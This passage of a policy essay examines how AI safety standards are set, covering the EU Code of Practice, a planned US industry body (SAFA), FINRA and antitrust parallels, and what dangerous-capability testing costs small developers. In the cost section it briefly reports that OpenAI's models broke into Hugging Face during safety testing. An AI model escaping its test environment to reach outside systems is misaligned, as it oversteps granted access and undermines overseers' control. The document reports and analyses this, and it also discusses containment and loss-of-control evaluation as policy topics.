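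The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard for the AI Act. The standard deals with risks to the organisation that uses it, whereas the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, instead agreed to go through the text line by line and keep what fitted. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026), CEN and CENELEC adopted the European version, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. The convenor of the working group responsible for it comes from Small Business Standards, which represents small firms.

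This is the clearest documented attempt in the European process to turn a text shaped by large companies into the norm, and it largely failed because a public authority knew enough to object. It concerned management systems, not model tests. The dispute also hurt firms that had hoped to rely on the standard, because it delayed the work by more than a year. Small companies are more likely to have to wait for the standard, while large ones can pay lawyers to interpret the Act in the meantime.

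### Thirteen chairs and nearly a thousand participants

The AI Office appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics and policy researchers, to lead the Code of Practice's four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text without national delegations or votes, published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and completed the final version in July 2025.

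Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 submissions before drafting began. Participants could comment on each draft. Companies that provide general-purpose models also had workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs that other participants did not attend. Based on this, Corporate Europe Observatory predicted in January 2025 that the providers would do most of the work.

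That prediction mistook the companies' access to the chairs for control over the text. The chairs had that control, and several of the duties described in the previous section go beyond what the companies were doing. But access is still valuable, because a company in a workshop can hear which parts of a draft the chairs are unsure about and answer their doubts on the spot. Someone who sends a written comment is competing with hundreds of others and may never learn why it failed. Separate meetings were reasonable, since companies are unlikely to discuss unpublished test methods in front of a thousand people. But the chairs could have published a summary of each request and their answer to it without revealing those methods.

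The workshops separated participants by whether they provided general-purpose models, not by company size. Mistral, an entrant with models on the market, was therefore grouped with the providers. A startup that had not yet released a general-purpose model was grouped with the academics and campaigners, although the Code would eventually affect it more than it would affect most of them.

### Two requirements, from draft to final text

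External evaluation was among the most contested parts of the safety chapter. The third draft required developers to obtain an independent assessment of a model's systemic risks before release, including tests of the model, unless they could show that the model was sufficiently safe. CCIA Europe, a trade association that represents Google, Meta, Amazon and other technology companies, objected that these assessments were burdensome.

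The final Code requires outsiders to test the model, with the two exceptions already described, but leaves the broader judgement about risk to the developer and ultimately the AI Office. The industry wanted the duty removed and got a narrower one. The change also helps smaller developers, because a full outside assessment would take up a larger share of their budgets. It is unclear whether CCIA's objection caused the change. The chairs may have noticed how few organisations could carry out a full assessment.

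The list of compulsory risks also shrank. The second draft required every developer of a systemic-risk model to assess large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft moved this to a list of further risks to consider, and civil-society groups protested. Harmful manipulation stayed compulsory, even though OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its own framework during the drafting. This suggests that the companies were not dictating the list, since manipulation would have been easy to remove.

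Neither change gave any company's method a privileged place. Both left developers with fewer duties than an earlier draft would have, whatever their size.

### What the companies asked for

The same is true of most documented lobbying. In July 2025, when Meta refused to sign the Code, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained that it created legal uncertainty and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act. Google signed, but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets. That month dozens of European companies, including Mistral, asked the Commission to pause important parts of the Act for two years. Experts inside the standards committees said large companies wanted recommendations instead of requirements, because requirements cost money.

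CCIA's lobbying against external assessments is poor evidence of a plan to burden smaller developers. A company that wanted to raise its rivals' costs would support demanding rules. CCIA is trying to save its members money, and if it succeeds, Mistral saves money too. People who fear that weak rules will endanger the public can still object to such lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory's main complaint is that companies make the rules too light, almost the opposite of the startups' complaint that the rules are too heavy.

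Lobbying for weaker duties can still leave small firms worse off. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, large model developers argued during the AI Act negotiations that the rules should apply to the companies that deploy a model, not the company that built it. This would have shifted duties from the large developers to their customers, many of them small. Shrishak also argues that standards written for international use mostly benefit companies that sell in several jurisdictions. A small European firm that sells only at home gains less from a standard that also suits the American market.

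A company that fights a duty and loses can still try to have the duty written around its own procedures. The push for ISO/IEC 42001 somewhat resembled this. The company may not wish to harm anyone, and a lobbying paper would not state such a wish if it did. But no published lobbying paper on the Code's testing rules shows an incumbent asking the chairs to require its own test or to rule out a cheaper one.

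### Who signed

By August 2025 the Code's signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, along with smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha and Cohere. Meta declined to sign, and Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised other parts of the Code as harmful to innovation.

Meta did not sign, though it could have afforded the tests many times over, while Mistral signed with far less money. Both companies had chosen to publish weights, so neither size nor that choice explains who signed. xAI accepted the chapter with the testing duties and rejected the rest, so dangerous-capability tests were not the obstacle for that company, at least.

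Companies that signed the Code now discuss how to apply it in a taskforce that the AI Office set up and chairs. The Code leaves thresholds and much of the test design open, so these discussions may matter more to a small developer than the drafting did. If the signatories and the AI Office agree on how much elicitation is enough, a company outside the group will first learn of this when it submits its own report. Small signatories can also take part, but a company with a compliance department will find it easier to send someone.

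### Proposals for reform

Many people who want to change European standard-setting ask first for funding. Pouget and colleagues report that responses to the Commission's consultations repeatedly call for it, as a way to bring in independent academics and others who cannot work unpaid. Small Business Standards already receives about €1.65 million a year in EU grants for its work on all subjects, more than the consumer, environmental or trade-union organisation receives. StandICT, an EU programme that supports individual experts, has paid over €7 million to more than 900 people. That is an average of just under €8,000 each, enough for travel and some days of work but not for a year on a committee.

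A funded seat for "small firms" would also need a clearer purpose if the subject were frontier testing, because one representative could not speak for both the firms that build products on other companies' models and those that train their own. Most small AI firms are in the first group. They benefit from strict tests of the models they build on, because they learn what they are buying and pay little of the cost. An entrant that trains its own models has to run the tests.

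Corporate Europe Observatory wants the standards bodies to publish experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents, and it wants consultants to name their clients. It also wants rules on balance and conflicts of interest like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that the conflict rules would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and with them much of the necessary expertise. This is a fair objection to excluding people with an interest, but not to naming them. The Commission is also concerned that disclosure could affect CEN and CENELEC's business model. This concern is more serious because the organisations depend on selling standards, but a list of members' employers would hardly reduce those sales.

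*For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes letting the Commission specify when drafting must stay within the European system. That would have prevented the argument over ISO/IEC 42001, but it would also have produced a standard that fits less well with rules elsewhere.

Karen Yeung, a legal scholar, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, would go further, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. They would leave product compatibility and basic health and safety to standards bodies. Where a standard involves serious political disagreement or a conflict between a company and the people its product affects, they would have the Commission oversee the drafting of common specifications, with more public participation.

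The Code of Practice already resembles this second track in that a public authority organised it, independent experts wrote it, and anyone could read the drafts. This made companies less likely to control the text, but they still had private workshops and knew more about the tests than almost anyone else in the process. Common specifications on frontier testing would face the same problem unless the Commission published who asked for each change and why it agreed. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to write common specifications for high-risk systems, but would reconsider if JTC 21's finished standards proved inadequate.

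## The largest labs' plan for their own US standards body

In Europe, a public authority chose the people who wrote the Code of Practice, and the companies had to persuade them. In the United States, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have planned their own standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). As its founders, the three labs would clearly influence it, but it is less clear whether the body would make their own tests the norm, or whether smaller developers would be worse off.

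### From an essay to a plan

In June 2026 the labs had to deal with a government that had no fixed rules for releasing models. An export-control order led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), the company then negotiated for two and a half weeks to get them released. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same outcome, at first offered GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

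On July 14 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body under federal oversight in an essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Industry would provide most of the body's funding, because large-scale testing needs expensive specialists and a lot of computing power. The body would choose benchmarks and classify as frontier any model that scored above certain thresholds. Developers would submit these models for testing up to 30 days before release. Submission would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US.

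The essay proposes exempting models below the thresholds, "say from startups or academia", and giving open-source representatives seats on the board. Hassabis told Axios that independent members would hold a majority. But the body would at first develop its tests in consultation with the frontier labs. It would only later have the skill to write its own "held-out" tests, which developers cannot see and so cannot train their models to pass. The first tests would therefore probably look a lot like the labs' existing ones.

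The labs did not all want the same kind of body. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. That agency could block model releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Other executives found Hassabis's version easier to accept. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who endorsed it, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed licensing, preferred it to direct government regulation.

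The administration was already working on something similar. A Bloomberg story that appeared in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) described a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, to create an independent AI regulator. The regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises American financial markets. Officials had not decided who would fund the regulator, what tests it would run, or on what basis the SEC would oversee AI companies.

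Officials then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). The order had stalled by August 28, according to *US still pinning down AI approach as plans for self-regulating body reportedly* (Hess, 2026). 李 attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Zuckerberg also reportedly called President Trump about the proposal (Constantin, 2026, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*). The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything further.

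The three labs were discussing a standards body by early September at the latest. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* places the talks before September 12, when Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the talks on September 15, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said they had already lasted several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

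Five days after that report, Trump signed a separate agreement with the industry, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Zuckerberg came up with the idea and circulated the draft, according to press reports collected in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The one-page accord asks for four layers of safety controls and contains no penalties or timetable. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Microsoft and Amazon did not, although Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the other executives agreed to it.

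One very rich company helped to stop the plan that three others wanted, then wrote a much weaker accord that all of them signed. This does not look like a united industry writing its own rules. The accord leaves room for SAFA, because it calls for independent audits without settling who is qualified to do them.

### What SAFA would do

The fullest description of the plan dates from September, and the founders may have changed it since. In 李's account, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify auditors. It would also specify how labs should carry out their existing safety promises. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, already publishes guidance on these subjects but does not certify anyone.

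The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The US government already has a testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but some members doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex tests. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Kahn reports that Chris Fall resigned in July after about three months.

Membership was also open. The group did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many open-weight developers, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough, as measured by benchmarks SAFA would choose. A new developer would therefore be exempt while its models were weak and become subject to the tests around the time it began to compete with the founders. By then the founders would have had months or years to fit the tests to their own procedures. The exemption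 would save a small developer money, but the developer would also have little reason, and perhaps no right, to take part while the rules were still easy to change.

This could happen quickly. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hassabis would apply the rules to frontier models from any country, whether or not their developers publish the weights. A benchmark threshold would probably have covered Kimi K3, and Moonshot had no part in the three labs' talks.

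Exemption may also put startups at a commercial disadvantage. Hassabis told Axios that being designated a frontier lab would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset". If customers come to see it that way, a startup may volunteer for tests it is exempt from to avoid looking second-rate.

The founders had not said how SAFA would enforce its standards. It could fine a developer or block a release only if companies agreed to that by contract. But its standards could gain legal force in the same way as the Frontier Model Forum's reports, because Californian and European rules both refer to practices the industry accepts.

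### What the comparison with FINRA leaves out

Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the labs kept FINRA as the model for SAFA. FINRA, which its members fund, writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them.

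These powers rest on federal law, which since 1938 has allowed brokers' associations to regulate their members under the SEC's supervision. A broker that deals with the public generally has to belong to one. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, can change them, and hears appeals against its penalties. Even this may not be enough supervision, since a federal appeals court found in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel one brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

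Kahn writes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers in this way, but the Commodity Futures Trading Commission also supervises a similar body for futures traders. Congress has passed no law authorizing this for AI, so even the stalled executive order probably could not have forced developers to join.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as planned in September |
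|---|---|---|---|
| Source of power | Federal law | Voluntary at first, then a condition of release in the US | Not set out |
| Public supervision | The SEC approves rules and reviews penalties | Federal oversight | None |
| Board | More public than industry members; elected seats for small, mid-size and large firms | Mostly independent, with open-source representatives | Candidates for leading posts under discussion |
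| Who is covered | Nearly every broker that deals with the public | Any developer above the benchmark thresholds | Undecided |

FINRA's board shows one way to protect small firms. Member firms elect seven of its governors: three from firms with no more than 150 registered staff, one from mid-size firms, and three from firms with 500 or more. Governors from outside the industry outnumber the industry governors. About nine-tenths of member firms are small, so they have fewer seats than they would if seats were allotted by number of firms, but they are always represented on the board. SAFA could copy this only if it admitted small developers as members, and a body limited to frontier labs would have almost no small members.

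Small brokerages have become much rarer under FINRA, which had about 5,000 member firms at its creation in 2007 and about 3,300 in 2023. Most of the firms that disappeared were small. Compliance costs may have contributed, since a two-person brokerage has to follow many of the same procedures as a large one. But there was also a financial crisis in those years, along with many mergers and the collapse of trading commissions. Many financial advisers also moved to a different type of firm, which charges clients a fee and answers to the SEC or a state instead of FINRA. Some may have moved to escape FINRA's rules, and others because clients preferred paying a fee. The membership totals don't show how much each of these causes contributed.

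Critics of FINRA more often accuse it of being too lenient with large firms. Kahn cites Senator Elizabeth Warren, who has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it is supposed to protect. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that some larger brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than proper compliance. Small firms do not have that option. FINRA can also label a brokerage "restricted" to warn investors about it. The consultancy SLCG found that FINRA labelled no firms in the first year it had that power, although SLCG's own analysis of public records identified at least 13 that deserved the label.

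If AI followed this pattern, the large labs would get lenient treatment and small developers would bear the paperwork. FINRA draws these complaints despite public supervision, which SAFA would lack at first.

### When competitors write a standard together

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually accept joint standards because common rules can make products safer and easier to compare. But judges look at how the competitors set the standard and how it affected the firms left out. Two Supreme Court cases show how competitors can break the law by setting a safety standard.

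*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel had begun to win customers from the market leader, McDonnell & Miller. A McDonnell & Miller vice-president sat on the engineering society's subcommittee for that part of its boiler code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft an innocent-looking question to the society about devices of Hydrolevel's type. The society passed the question to the chairman, whose reply suggested that such devices were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salespeople showed the reply to customers. The Supreme Court held the society itself liable, although it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it.

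SAFA would face the same danger whenever staff on loan from a lab interpreted one of its standards. A startup could lose a contract over an unofficial letter expressing doubt about its elicitation method, even if the written standard allowed the method.

*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the pipes that protect electrical wiring in buildings. A fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipes in its electrical code, which many state and local governments adopted as law. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and paid their expenses. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies had followed the association's rules, and argued that they were in effect lobbying the governments that would adopt the code. The Court refused them the immunity given to lobbying because a private association had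 made the decision, and its members included people with a financial interest in it.

A lab can generally ask Congress for a rule that would ruin its competitors without violating antitrust law, which protects petitions to the government. If it arranges the same result by a vote inside SAFA, it risks an antitrust suit. For an entrant, this is one advantage of a private body over a statute, although a startup would need years and a great deal of money to bring such a suit.

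SAFA could lower the risk by admitting developers of different sizes, publishing its reasons, and letting rejected applicants appeal. Agreements to slow down are harder to defend. Hassabis suggested that the standards body might coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs" if the danger were serious enough. To an antitrust lawyer, competitors who agree to delay their products look much like a cartel restricting output. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed that developers jointly stop work when tests revealed dangerous capabilities, but considered antitrust law a major obstacle.

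Government supervision can make lawful an agreement between competitors that would ordinarily be illegal. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court let the exchange's members fix their commissions because Congress had given the SEC power over those rates and the SEC had used it. SAFA's founders could not rely on that argument unless a government agency supervised them too.

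Congress could instead exempt safety cooperation from antitrust law. In 2004 it gave standards organisations limited protection. If an organisation notifies the authorities of its work, a plaintiff who wins can recover only the actual damage, not three times the amount. The organisation must follow an open and balanced process, and the companies that take part get no protection. An exemption for AI safety could also cover the companies. If it applied only to sharing test results and reporting incidents, it would remove a real worry with little harm to competition. If it also applied to thresholds, the certification of auditors and joint pauses, a startup in Hydrolevel's position might have no case. A compromise based on the 2004 law would protect companies only if they let outsiders take part.

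### The bill Anthropic drafted

The labs can also draft legislation themselves. On October 16 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), under the bill the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

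Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It was also weaker than Amodei's proposal in the summer for an agency that could stop a release without first going to court. Anthropic may have scaled back its request to what it thought Congress would pass, or it may have preferred lighter rules for itself.

Like the lobbying over the European Code, the bill is poor evidence that a lab wants to burden smaller rivals. A high bar for blocking a model protects new entrants as much as it protects Anthropic, and fewer conflicting state laws would probably help any small developer those laws cover. Evaluators without licences are also cheaper to hire. People who want dangerous models stopped have the most reason to complain.

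### Who would check the evaluators

Both SAFA and the White House accord depend on independent auditors, and few people can do the work. The people discussed for the role of SAFA's scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who did much to start the practice of tying safeguards to tested capabilities. 李 notes that the working group had not approached everyone on the list.

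Both candidates once worked at OpenAI, and Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board while also advising CAISI. If Barnes took the post while still running METR, an evaluator, she would be advising the body that certifies evaluators, including METR's competitors.

METR responds to doubts about its independence by saying that it has not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though some have given it free access to models and computing credits. Refusing fees removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But METR still needs the labs' permission to test a model before release, and a lab that disliked one report could be less generous the next time. A legal right of access would protect evaluators better than any promise not to take payment.

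A dispute over a mathematics test shows how secrecy can make such ties worse. In January 2025 it emerged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI, and had access to most of them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. Epoch admitted that it should have insisted on telling them earlier. It also said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping a separate set that OpenAI could not access. OpenAI may well have kept to the agreement, but outsiders could not check.

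Excluding anyone who has worked for a lab would cause a different problem. The Trump administration dropped its first choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic, and his replacement lasted three months. Congress dealt with a similar conflict in accounting after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. It moved much of the supervision of auditors from the accounting profession to a board whose members the SEC appoints. A similar board for AI could hire former lab employees without letting the labs decide whose work was good enough.

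### What critics say, and how the labs answer

In September, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Gomez as accepting that AI needs guardrails. Gomez wrote that the dispute is over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with all three labs to sell models to businesses, so it has an interest here too. It has signed the EU's Code, so it evidently does not object to safety rules as such.

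Meta's position is less clear. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the labs' body, but two weeks later Zuckerberg was promoting his own industry agreement. He described it to reporters as "a start" that the whole industry could accept. The agreement has no penalties or deadline, so it places no burden on small developers and very little on Meta.

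Other critics fear that the labs would be too easy on themselves. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the Code's working groups, saw practical reasons to start with voluntary tests, but asked for a clear timetable for making them compulsory and for independent audits of whether companies had met the standards. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader …* (Steele, 2026) draws on the history of finance to argue that self-regulators can do a narrow job but cannot replace public oversight.

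*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes taking the central decisions away from companies. Federal science, security and health agencies would have six months to set hazard levels for AI, similar to those the government already uses for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs. Riskier models would need stronger safeguards, and independent examiners would work inside the companies. Small developers would at least know what the government expected of them. But the agencies would need staff who understand frontier models well enough to set the levels, and most such people work for the labs.

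Hassabis anticipates several of these objections in his essay. Industry money would pay for talent and computing power that the body could not otherwise afford, independent experts would sit on the board, and the tests would become compulsory once they worked. These answers are reasonable for the body he described in July but weaker as a defence of SAFA, because the September plan no longer included federal oversight, and the founders had not yet committed to a board with an independent majority or to seats for open-weight developers. The three labs had wanted a federal role, but the White House told them to agree among themselves.

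Gomez's and Bengio's complaints could both be right, because a standards body could be lenient with its founders while burdening everyone else. Some critics of FINRA describe a similar pattern.

### Several licensed bodies instead of one

Some scholars would let private organisations write the tests without giving any one of them a monopoly. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The government would check whether the regulators were achieving those results and revoke the licences of those that were not. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a voluntary version, in which developers certified by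 an authorised private body would get some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models.

A small developer could choose a regulator that suits it. One regulator might specialise in open-weight models and another in cheap tests for companies with fifty employees. Neither would have to copy Anthropic's testing pipeline if the government accepted that its tests caught the same dangers. The regulators would also have a reason to look for cheaper methods, while an organisation run by companies that have already paid for expensive ones may not.

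Developers may choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities picked and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bad securities. The threat of losing their licences should discourage regulators from being lenient, but only if the government notices the leniency before it leads to an accident. The government would need enough expertise of its own to compare two regulators' tests for biological weapons, which is difficult when even Anthropic and OpenAI set different thresholds on the same questions.

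Frontier AI may also be too small a market for several private regulators. There are only a handful of large developers, so a regulator that lost Google's business could lose much of its income, and that risk could make it lenient when marking Google's tests. Qualified staff are also scarce, and four organisations would be harder to staff than one. Hadfield and Clark's scheme might work better if the government collected the fees and shared them out, so that no regulator depended on a single client.

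SAFA could apply for a licence under such a system, like any other organisation. The three labs could still use it to develop tests together and contribute their expertise. A startup that thought SAFA's methods unsuitable could take its model to another licensed body, if one had been set up with enough funding and biologists.

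## What testing costs a small developer

Running a model through automated tests is fairly cheap, and researchers have published good figures for the cost. Expert testers, human comparison groups and secure computers probably cost more, but their costs are harder to estimate. The most detailed estimate of what European rules would cost assumes a company already has its own team of testers, whereas a small developer may have to start from nothing.

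### Running the tests

The best public accounts of testing costs come from tests of general ability. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or roughly $4,400 per model. The tests did not cover cybersecurity or help with weapons, so the figure is only the cost of running a broad set of automated tests.

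Cyber tests can cost even less. *SecProbe* (2026) budgets about $5,000 to test nine models on 353 security tasks, with two sets of tools for each model, which is less than a dollar per attempt. Tests of whether a model could automate AI research, another risk in the EU's Code of Practice, cost more because the model needs graphics processors for hours at a time. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts one pass of PaperBench, in which a model tries to reproduce 20 research papers, at about $9,500.

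A single pass may not be enough. Benchmark designers usually repeat runs to measure a model's reliability. Repeated runs also matter in dangerous capability assessments, because an attacker who fails seven times may succeed on the eighth. Running the full nine-model leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000, or $36,000 per model. Developers also test unfinished versions of their models. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass of a coding benchmark cost over $2,200 for the most expensive of three models, and a development cycle can involve dozens of passes.

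Most of these figures are based on the prices AI companies charge customers. A developer testing its own model pays for the computing but not for another company's profit, so its bill may be lower.

Elicitation multiplies the running costs because testers have to try several combinations of prompts and tools to find which brings out the most ability. The closest published figure comes from a project called Exgentic, which spent $22,000 comparing agent set-ups and found a 33-fold difference in cost on identical tasks. Spending more per attempt does not reliably help. Kapoor and colleagues found that longer reasoning lowered models' accuracy in most runs.

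Cutting costs in this part of the pipeline can be dangerous. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents that attack and defend computer systems, stopped any attempt that went over a set budget and counted it as a failure. This rule is reasonable for comparing products, and most of the successful models finished well under the limit. In a dangerous capability assessment, though, a tight limit makes a model look safer than it is, and developers with the least money have the strongest reason to set one.

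### Building tests and keeping them secure

AI can now write some tests cheaply. *SecProbe* used five AI agents to create security tasks from software projects at about $0.64 each, or about $226 for all 353. But the strongest models already do well on routine cyber tests, and harder tests may need unpublished information. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a client who wanted a test in which models exploit serious flaws still unknown to the software's makers. Canal's team would have to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for information about each flaw, bidding against governments such as Russia's and North Korea's.

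One frontier company told Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet. If so, the company gets its test material almost free, while a new developer with a weaker model has to pay for it.

The EU's spending gives some idea of what a fuller set of tests costs. In 2025 the AI Office sought contractors to help it assess systemic-risk models, in a tender that Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put at about €9 million. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a forum post, lists €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, €2 million for cyberattacks and €1.8 million for loss of control. According to the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* notice, each contractor would run workshops on threat scenarios and thresholds, build private tests and adapt public ones. On request, contractors would also red-team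 models and study how much a model helps people. These budgets are for whole programmes covering many companies' models. A developer with one model would need less, but still some of each kind of work.

Cyber tests also need computers that the model cannot escape from. During safety testing in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The costs in *Beyond Success Rate* leave out servers, storage and the time analysts spend reviewing the results. A large lab can spread the cost of a secure facility over many models and use it all year, while a startup may need one for only a few weeks.

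### Paying people

Collecting human scores for comparison can cost far more than running the model. In the RNA test from Anthropic's September system card, the model made eight attempts of two hours each. Computing time would cost $40 at $2.50 an hour, a typical price for a high-end graphics processor. The tokens would add at most $600, even at the $75 per million that Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.1 output in 2025. The 57 people who did the same task spent up to 171 hours on it in total. At an assumed $200 an hour, their time would cost up to about $34,000, not including the cost of recruiting them or obtaining the unpublished data.

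RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks, shows a similar gap. Running a model through it once costs $140 to $840 in computing, while the human scores come from 71 attempts by experts, each lasting up to eight hours. Later users can reuse the human scores.

Expert red-teaming also takes a lot of skilled labour. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises developers to run cheap benchmarks first and bring in red teams only if the scores suggest dangerous capabilities. This would spare a startup with a weak model most of the expense, but it would not help one whose model had caught up with the incumbents', since Anthropic does not rely on automated tests alone for its strongest models.

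Outside evaluations have no clear market price, partly because some of the best-known evaluators, such as METR, do not take payment from AI companies for them. The British government received bids of about £64,000 for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies*, but that was a review of methods, not a test of a model. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its budget pays for testing models from several companies, doing research and funding other people's research, and few startups could afford anything like it.

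Developers may also have to report safety incidents by legal deadlines. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that California allows 15 days and New York 72 hours. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* lists the EU Code's deadlines as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. A company under all three regimes needs someone available, even at weekends, who can recognise a reportable incident and knows which deadline applies. A large legal department can share out weekend duty, but in a company of fifty people the job may fall to an engineer.

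### Estimates for particular laws

The Code contains no cost estimate and says only that assessing and reducing systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources". The most useful calculation for Europe, which predates the Code, is in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a non-profit that favoured strict rules. It estimates the cost of the European Parliament's draft requirements for general-purpose models, using public salary and hardware data, interviews at AI companies and evaluators, and some cost figures from other regulated industries.

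| Operations used in training | Total investment in the model | Extra in-house tests | Outside tests | Documentation and quality management | Compliance as a share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.36 million | €0.10 million | €0.36 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.48 million | €0.14 million | €0.36 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €0.64 million | €0.41 million | €0.36 million | 0.07% |

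The Future Society called testing costs negligible. Several of its assumptions may overstate them, including that staff earn San Francisco salaries and that the model fails its first outside evaluation and needs a second. For professional red teamers, it used the highest salary it could find in Anthropic's job advertisements, €424,906 a year.

But the same table also supports the small developers' complaint. The largest model requires about 33 times as much investment as the smallest, but less than twice the compliance costs. As a share of investment, compliance costs are therefore 19 times as high for the developer of the smallest model.

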